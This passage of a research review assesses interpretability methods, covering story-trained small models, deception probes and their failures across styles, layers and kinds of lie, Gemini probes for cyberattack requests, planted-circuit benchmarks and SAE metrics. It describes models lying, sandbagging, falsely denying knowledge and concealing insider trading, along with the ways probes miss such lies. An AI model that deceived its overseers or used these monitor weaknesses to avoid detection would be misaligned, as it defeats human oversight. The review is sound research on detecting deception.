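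If a model has few features, a sparse autoencoder may have room for nearly all of them. There would then be little of the competition between common and rare features that Michaud and colleagues described. A sparse autoencoder could therefore look complete on a story model but miss many features in a larger one.

A component that has memorised part of the template can also look as if it tracks grammar or plot. Eldan and Li listed the tokens that most strongly activated a few neurons in a model with 1 million parameters. One neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and another to action verbs. The neuron with the highest activation, number 54 in layer 7, seemed to respond to the first appearance of the main character. Its five example sentences include "Once upon a time, there was a modest girl named Sue" and "On the mountain, there was a small boy named Tim".

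All five sentences contain the word "named" followed by a name, so a neuron that responded to any name after "named" could have produced the same list. This explanation is untested. Researchers could test it by writing one story whose hero appears without that word ("Tom woke up early") and another in which "named" introduces a minor character near the end. Eldan and Li used only 20 stories from their own dataset, where these cases may be rare.

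Eldan and Li also looked at two neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found no apparent role for either. They took this as preliminary evidence that small models are easier to interpret. But they used the same 20 children's stories for both models, so a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to legal or medical text would have had nothing to respond to. In BERT, too, what a neuron seemed to mean depended on the corpus.

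As with the latent for "living room", a mistaken label for neuron 54 might do no harm until someone used it to predict what the neuron does on other text. The same problem can arise in a much larger model fine-tuned on narrow data.

### SimpleStories

Finke and colleagues built a replacement, SimpleStories, with about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. They used a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and much more detailed prompts. Every prompt specified a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (such as secret societies), a style (such as lyric) and a narrative feature (such as inner monologue). Half of the prompts also included a point of grammar, and a third included a type of author, such as "a pedant". To vary the openings, the prompts specified the first word's part of speech and initial letter.

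They measured the diversity of the result in several ways. One is the share of n-grams, or runs of n words, that are distinct:

diversity = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

One measure of a text's diversity is the share of its n-word sequences that are different. "The cat saw the cat" contains four pairs of words, three of them different, so its diversity for n = 2 is 0.75. Another measure is how far a file compressor can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. A third is the average similarity between pairs of stories. SimpleStories was more varied than TinyStories by all three. The most common four-word sequence in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of stories. Its stories are also longer, averaging 225 words against 175 in TinyStories, so each has more chances to contain any given phrase. Comparing the percentages for the two datasets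 therefore understates the difference in repetition.

The improvement in sentence structure was smaller. Finke and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and listed the 100 most common sequences of six parts of speech. Every TinyStories story contains at least one of these sequences, as do 89% of SimpleStories stories. GPT-4o mini also rated SimpleStories as much more diverse than TinyStories and about as simple, but it had generated the SimpleStories stories itself.

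Finke and colleagues then trained five models with between 1.25 million and 35 million parameters. They report that, according to a GPT-based judge, these models wrote better stories than TinyStories-33M, which has 68 million parameters including its token vectors. But they also report that TinyStories-33M nearly matched their best model on grammar, so their smallest models are unlikely to have beaten it by much on that measure.

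They describe this as better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from the same amount of text. However, the comparison is between finished models of different sizes, and much of the gain came from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Finke and colleagues trained the same design on SimpleStories with GPT-2's tokenizer and with their own, which has only 4,096 tokens. With their own, coherence was 26.7 points out of 100 higher and overall quality was 27.5 points higher. Both versions learned from the same stories, so better stories can't explain the difference. They did not make a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, and they acknowledge that one would have helped to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

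Finke and colleagues' evidence on interpretability comes mainly from the one-layer models. In both the TinyStories and SimpleStories models, most of the strongest links between one token and the next joined two pieces of the same word, such as "complet" and "ing". In the TinyStories model, about 10% of the top 100 links joined separate words, such as "ran" and "to", and 6–10% of the strongest links overall involved stray characters from corrupted stories. In the SimpleStories model, links between whole words were less concentrated among the strongest. This shows that the model memorised fewer stock phrases, but not that people find it easier to understand. Finke and colleagues say there is no good substitute for researchers' judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

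They also trained probes to recover each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature from a model's activations. Probes on a network with random parameters were about 40% as accurate as probes on the trained network. Even on more varied text, part of a probe's success can come from the words alone, because a story about pirates contains the word "ship" whether or not the network has learned anything.

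### Simple wording and repetitive text

Many researchers have assumed that tiny models can learn from TinyStories because its language is easy to read. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this with two corpora that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote from nearly identical prompts. For LlamaTales-Jr, the prompts specified words for a five-year-old. For LlamaTales-GRE, they specified a style suited to college graduates and vocabulary at the level of the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. The table compares both corpora with TinyStories and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of filtered web pages. Each corpus has about 1 billion tokens.

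| Corpus | US school grade needed to read it | Coherence (out of 100) | Distinct pairs of tokens | Distinct runs of four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 | 2.9 million | 88 million |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 89.5 | 3.7 million | 110 million |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 94.4 | 7.9 million | 161 million |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 77.4 | 42.6 million | 574 million |

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models from 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting token vectors, on each corpus. Each model continued 1,000 excerpts, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the continuations for coherence. The largest model trained on LlamaTales-GRE was about as coherent as Llama-3.1-70B when both continued LlamaTales-GRE stories. It also learned faster than the models trained on children's stories, with a coherence score above 85 after the first of ten passes through the data. Easy wording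 therefore does not explain why small models become fluent.

They proposed statistical simplicity instead, meaning that the same sequences of tokens recur often. To test this, they divided the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio was close to 1 for all the machine-written corpora and much lower for web text. FineWeb-Edu is about as hard to read as LlamaTales-GRE, but it has more than five times as many distinct pairs of tokens.

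The evidence against readability is stronger than the evidence for statistical simplicity. Models learned LlamaTales-GRE faster than LlamaTales-Jr even though it has twice as many distinct pairs, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple count of repeated sequences. The case for statistical simplicity rests mostly on comparing machine-written text with web text, which also differ in range of subjects, noise and coherence. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick use their counts as a proxy for a broader kind of regularity that they have not yet measured.

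The models were fluent only in the kind of text they had learned from. Models trained on LlamaTales-GRE did poorly on LlamaTales-Jr openings, even though the same model had written both corpora. Only TinyStories and LlamaTales-Jr were similar enough for some coherence to carry over. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that repetitive text causes both the fluency and the narrowness. If so, the regularity that lets a tiny model write well also makes it easy for researchers to mistake a template for a general rule. SimpleStories suggests that researchers can reduce the repetition considerably before a small model stops writing coherently.

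### What a result on a story model supports

The main argument for these models is that they take little enough compute to allow experiments that would be impossible on a large model. Finke and colleagues could train any of their models within 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They studied how closely a model's final vectors cluster when the next token is the same, and found that this clustering increased with model size and was correlated with better predictions. They also trained many copies that differed only in their random seed, which let them show that the correlation did not depend on size alone. The low compute requirements also let researchers who test knowledge removal on TinyStories retrain a model without the data in question.

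Eldan and Li could also check whether a phrase in a model's output occurred anywhere in its training text, and researchers can analyze every parameter of a one-layer model. This access makes story models useful for ruling out methods. If a method can't find a mechanism that a small model has been shown to have, there is little reason to trust it on a large model. The test requires evidence that the mechanism exists; otherwise, a search for abstract reasoning in a five-layer story model, for example, may fail simply because the model has none.

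In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on TinyStories with an extra mechanism that allows only a few neurons and attention units to be active at a time, and switched the mechanism off after training. The model had more localised circuits, including for indirect object identification, and predicted text about as well as before. So this kind of training can separate simple functions in a small model. It is unknown whether it can also separate complicated ones, and Ferrao and colleagues did not expect highly intricate circuits to develop from such simple stories.

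In general, success on a story model shows that a method can recover simple structure from repetitive text, or that a mechanism can form under those conditions. It doesn't show how often the method will succeed on a model trained on web text. Researchers can strengthen the result with little extra work by repeating the analysis on a model trained on SimpleStories.

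## Probes: the source of the training text and the size of the model

Machine-written text also affects probes. Training a deception probe requires examples of a model deceiving someone. Natural examples are rare, so researchers usually stage them, and the probe may learn to recognise the staging instead of the deception.

### How researchers fit a probe

Most probes use logistic regression. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records a vector x for each one at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply. The probe turns this vector into a probability of deception,

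p = σ(w·x + b)

where the sigmoid function σ keeps p between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The weights define a direction, and the probe scores a text by how far its vector lies along it.

Many directions can fit the same examples. Google's largest Gemma 3 model represents each token with 5,376 numbers, so with 1,200 training examples, some direction will almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held back from training. But if those examples were staged in the same way, a probe that detects the staging will pass the test.

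Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train probes when honest examples are plentiful and deceptive ones are scarce, using spam and honesty detection as test cases. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negative examples usually worked better than balancing the two classes. Adding positive examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse. Larger models needed fewer positive examples.

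Researchers often stage deception with instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher writes a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into the model's reply. In one copy, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. The probe is trained to tell the two copies apart without the last five tokens of the reply, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

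The reply is the same in both copies, so any difference in the activations comes from the system prompt. The text is also off-policy, meaning the model being probed did not write it.

### Text that the model did not write

A model may process a lie differently when reading it than when writing it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared probes trained on the two kinds of text. The off-policy examples, which the model only read, came from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply prepared in advance. For the on-policy examples, the Llama model under study wrote both replies itself, and another language model checked them. This produced a usable pair for about 90% of the prompts.

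These replies were closer in style to the model's normal writing than DolusChat's short replies were, but they were still staged, because the researchers had prompted the model to lie.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026) found that a probe can work better when it is trained on the model's own text. They trained one probe for Llama 3.3 70B on instruction pairs and another on 3,285 answers the model had written. On five other datasets of the model's lies and honest answers, the first probe's average AUROC was 0.778, and the second's was 0.100 higher. The two training sets differed in content as well as authorship, so authorship may not account for the whole gain.

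Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which replies were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, while one trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. The spontaneous examples, which are the hardest to collect, were therefore the better training data. The directions for the two settings overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

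The 0.918 figure is for the best of several token positions. When the probes also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The scenarios were also machine-written, and Luikham did not confirm that they were realistic.

Luikham also found that a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604 just before the reply began, so the prompt gave little indication of whether the model would deceive. In the instructed examples, by contrast, the instruction in the prompt determines the label.

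The subject and format of a probe's training text matter, as well as its author. While training a model from preferences, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to decide which answers an expensive reviewer should check. When the probe's training data matched the task, larger models told fewer undetected lies. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained 1B model's answers and 14% of the 405B model's. When the probe was trained on a different dataset, it could flag so many honest answers that the method became impractical.

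### The same lies in a different style

In the single-author preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) varied both the style of the text and the size of the model. The study used four Gemma 3 models of nearly the same design, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to give a deliberately false answer. When asked which highway Bob Dylan revisited in an album title, the 27B model answered Route 61 with the first prompt and Route 66 with the second.

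Probes that read the last token of the reply had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then added a style to both prompts, for example by asking the model to answer like a pirate. Kumar tested the same probes on 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each of eight styles.

| Style of the replies | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
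| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Average of all eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

The 27B probe was no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more closely, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

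Kumar next trained probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original examples plus four of the styles: pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic. On the other four styles, which were left out of training, the probes averaged 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data entirely explains the apparent effect of size.

The paper's own figures point to another cause. The original 27B probe read layer 27, but the style-trained probe read layer 34. Here are the averages for the 27B model on the four unseen styles:

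| Layer | Styles in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | None | 0.485 |
| 34 | None | 0.921 |
| 34 | Four | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, before the probe was trained on any styles. The plain 4B probe also improved, from an average of 0.78 in the first experiment to 0.916 on these styles in the second, but the paper's explanation about layers covers only the 27B model. In the second experiment, the two sizes performed about equally well without style training, which added about 0.06 to each. Model size probably did not cause the collapse, and narrow training data accounts for only a small part of it.

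Ordinary validation, on replies without an added style, could not have prevented the poor choice of layer. The AUROC on those replies was above 0.996 at every layer past the first 30% of the network, so it was almost no help in choosing a layer that would work on new styles.

These probes may also not detect lying at all. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive replies, the model gave the right answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these replies just like the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. Kumar acknowledges that the probes may be detecting the system prompt.

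The labels are only approximate, because a program checked whether the expected answer appeared word for word. It counted one reply as a lie for saying "World War II" where the answer key had "WWII". But errors like this are unlikely to explain why the probes treated right and wrong answers alike. Kumar also tested whether the probes were only measuring the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of their scores that correlated with this uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

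A classifier given only the words of the replies scored about 0.56 for the 1B model and 0.48 for the 27B model. Simple differences in wording therefore can't explain the probes' near-perfect scores, so the system prompt is a likelier source.

Training on more styles doesn't solve this problem. The deceptive prompt began with "Deliberately give a false answer" in every style, so the score of 0.98 could mean that the probe detects this instruction even when a different style request follows it. Such a probe might still be useful for detecting that someone has told a model to lie, but there is no reason to expect it to detect a lie that the model tells without being told to.

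### One deception signal or several?

Kumar also tested whether a probe for one kind of deception detects another. The tests used the factual questions, conversations in which the model played a deceptive character, and answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe when asked separately. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset. The table shows the AUROCs on the others.

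| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Facts → beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Beliefs → facts | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 is worse than chance. At 0.147, the probe gives the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs. Reversing its scores would make it fairly accurate, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples of the new kind.

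Kumar reports that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The evidence for this trend is weak, because only the largest model stands out. The averages of the six results are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, from the smallest model to the largest. A follow-up analysis in the paper gives averages of 0.71 for the 12B model and 0.60 for the 27B model on what should be the same tests, and Kumar doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset did not improve the average.

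Kumar rejects a single deception direction, partly because the direction of greatest variation in the activations gives an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while the top five directions together give more than 0.90. But the direction of greatest variation needn't be the one that separates lies from honest answers. The full probe also uses just one direction, yet it was nearly perfect on its own dataset. The failures of transfer are much better evidence against a single deception direction.

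Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) trained probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about others, such as science. The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. But the examples shared a template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned it.

#### Matching the probe to the lie

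Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a different instruction pair would suit each kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of statements explained only 2.5% in Gemma, but all the statements were simple facts, so the source of the text may still matter.

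They then tested probes on ten datasets of replies that the model had written itself:

| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test results to choose among pairs for 16 types of deception. They also generated new scenarios for each type. The probe designed for a given type beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only 8. Many probes for different types gave similar scores. The scores for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, for example, were strongly correlated, so there are probably fewer distinct signals than types.

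In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, although its instructions favour protecting the company. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with a pair about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to a model departing from what its role calls for.

#### Lies about what the model knows

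Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a harder test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In one of its seven datasets, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five types of probe on the activations of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probes' AUROCs on the false denials tested were between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

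Al Zami and colleagues point to the wording instead. In the Llama 3.3 70B part of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Labeling a reply a lie whenever it denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that had learned to treat "I do not know" as a sign of honesty would therefore rate most of the lies as more honest than most of the honest answers.

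The layer made a large difference here too. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs at two layers of the Llama model. It scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. The layer 40 score is less impressive than it looks, because 2.5% of random directions at that layer scored above 0.926. At a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe detected none of the 139 lies.

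When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer.", the layer-40 probe scored 0.779, while most random directions scored no higher than 0.733. The probe may therefore have picked up something besides the wording, although the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

#### What more varied examples add

Probes often perform better on new datasets when they are trained on several datasets at once. In the study by Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the other five. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850.

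Moustafa and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The mixture was not the best training set for any of their four test datasets. However, all three kinds of lie came from DolusChat, so the mixture was still narrow, with much the same format throughout.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one domain missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every dataset. One direction can therefore cover several known kinds of lie, but because those kinds were in the training data, the result doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind.

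In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a general signal of deception within a single training set. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for the few that worked best on each new dataset, still using only role-play to set the probe's weights.

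| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model, without those labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |

About 15 directions were enough for each of these targets. The role-play activations therefore contained a signal that transferred, but the ordinary probe had relied on other directions. The middle row is an upper bound because choosing its directions required labels, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar kind of deception. To choose directions without labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each one and rate how general it seemed. This worked well for insider trading but helped only slightly with sandbagging. Their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training set.

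Together, these results are consistent with a partly shared signal for lying, plus others specific to a situation or a way of eliciting lies. This would explain why Luikham's two directions overlap, and why a probe can often transfer a little but not reliably. Training on a single staged dataset does not favor the shared signal, but training on more varied examples can, if they vary in the features that would otherwise let the probe identify lies without it.

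### Probes for Gemini

Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Test examples are easier to create for this task than for deception, because experts can label a request without knowing what the model believes. Detection is still difficult because many harmless requests, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, resemble harmful ones.

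The main difficulty was length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by combining requests with large amounts of computer code. A standard linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Suppose an attack request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average score is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but about −0.99 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, so the probe misses the request even though every relevant token scored 10.

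An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights still spread over the whole prompt. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues calculated a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and used the highest result. In the example, a window inside the request scores 10 however long the prompt is.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
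|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe with windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% |

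Taking the maximum score across windows works only if the score within each window is reliable, because a long prompt has many windows and any of them can score high by accident. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe without any change to its design, but took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe did about as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Researchers knew that prompt length would change in use, so they could build a probe that was less sensitive to it. That is harder to do when the change is an unfamiliar style or kind of lie.

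A better architecture did not eliminate all errors. The windowed probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations, and no detector was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear prompts and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. This gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty in the estimates was large. The combination also reduces the cost of monitoring, but it can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar text, because the probe doesn't pass those prompts to the language model.

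## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can score a probe that detects cyberattack requests because experts can label the requests. Nobody can label the circuits or features of a large language model in this way, since they are what researchers are trying to find. Researchers can instead build a known mechanism into a network and check whether a method finds it. They can also run the method on a network that has learned nothing and check whether it still appears to find something.

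### Planting a circuit

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations gather information from other positions, as an attention head does, and others act on each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. Tracr assigns each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, places each operation after those it depends on, and sets the weights to match.

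One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward network writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the tokens so far. For the input "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method that searches the full model for a circuit should return those two components.

Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *INTERPBENCH* (2024). Most of their weights are zero, and their features never overlap. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to have known circuits but more ordinary weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect objects. For each network, they assigned every component of the intended circuit to a component of the new transformer, then used training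 to reduce three errors:

1. When they swap an assigned component's activation for its value on another input, the new network should give the same output as the original program after the same swap.
2. When they swap the activation of a component with no assigned role, the output should stay correct.
3. With no swap, the output should be correct.

Suppose the input is "a x b x" and the swapped activations come from "x x x x". If the experimenters swap the feed-forward network's output, the program gives 1 at the last position, so the new network must also give 1. If they swap an unassigned attention head, the answer must remain 1/2.

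An earlier form of this training lacked the second error, and components outside the intended circuit affected the output. With the second error included, swapping an unassigned component changed at most 9% of the answers in any of the 16 main networks, and usually none. The new weights also resembled normally trained weights more closely than compiled weights did. On the task about "x", the KL divergence from the normally trained weights, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.16 for the new weights and 6.87 for the compiled ones.

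Even so, the planted circuit is an imperfect answer key. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components with their averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. During training they had swapped these components one at a time, so several may have learned to compensate for one another. To discourage this in 69 later networks, they swapped about half of the unassigned components at once. Circuits found by hand are probably worse answer keys. In GPT-2 Small, some components outside the accepted circuit for identifying indirect objects affect the answer more than some components inside it.

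Gupta and colleagues tested five methods of finding circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and a variant does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, and a variant with integrated gradients averages several such estimates. Gupta and colleagues measured each method's AUROC for distinguishing connections in the planted circuit from the rest. The paper gives the AUROCs only as plots, but it lists how often a randomly chosen ACDC result would score higher than a randomly chosen result from each other method.

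| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and the component version of subnetwork probing, so the planted circuits helped distinguish the two methods. But the paper's conclusion that ACDC is substantially better than both versions is too strong, since 0.54 is close to chance (0.5).

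Planting the circuits may also have affected the ranking. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every check, and the small gradients may have handicapped gradient-based methods. ACDC also tended to find circuits more easily in the compiled networks than in the trained ones, so how a circuit got into a network influences how easy it is to find.

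Like the story models, these networks are most useful for ruling out methods, and Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard. But a failure counts against a method only if planting the algorithm did not cause it, and with such small gradients it might have. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because each network carries out one algorithm, while a language model carries out a huge number of tasks with the same components.

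### Networks that have learned nothing

These networks also have too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. Some copies had Pythia's own parameters from before its first training step. In others, they replaced each matrix of parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They did this both with and without replacing the vectors that represent tokens. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token was repeated.

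They scored the SAEs' latents with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and describes the latent. It then receives new texts with some tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the latent is active on those tokens. An AUROC summarises how accurate these judgements are.

In the 70M model, the random copies scored lower than the trained model. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that the score clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in Pythia-6.9B the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Good results on a small model were therefore not enough to justify relying on the score in a larger one.

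A random network can score well because it still preserves information about its input. Suppose a token's vector x is a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the features that are present and D turns them into a vector. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network can make its input look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

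In its top examples, one latent from the middle of the untrained 6.9B model was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to trainers at a tennis club, medical training equipment or sports shoes. A language model can easily predict where such a latent will be active, even though the latent reflects only the spelling of a word. By contrast, one latent from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

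To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t·log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. This entropy is zero for a latent that is active only on "trainers" and higher for one that responds to many words. In the trained models it rose in later layers, but in the random models it stayed low. Some latents in the trained 6.9B model combined high entropy with an accurate description. In the random copies, latents that responded to many words tended to have poor descriptions.

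The result therefore undermines the average score, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningless. A set of latents that mostly recognise single words can still have a high average. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. They recommend routinely reporting scores for a random network, and they regard entropy as only a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is.

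### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers choose between SAE designs largely by their scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether those scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the truth when the true features are known.

Two tests did especially badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'.

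To compare the tests with the truth, Chanin used artificial activations, each a sum of a few of 16,384 known feature directions. He trained 35 SAEs on them and measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its directions with the real ones and averaging their similarity. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and this measure. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means it reverses the order. The middle column comes from repeated runs of each test on a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

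| Test | Variation between repeated runs | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 2.8% | 0.60 |

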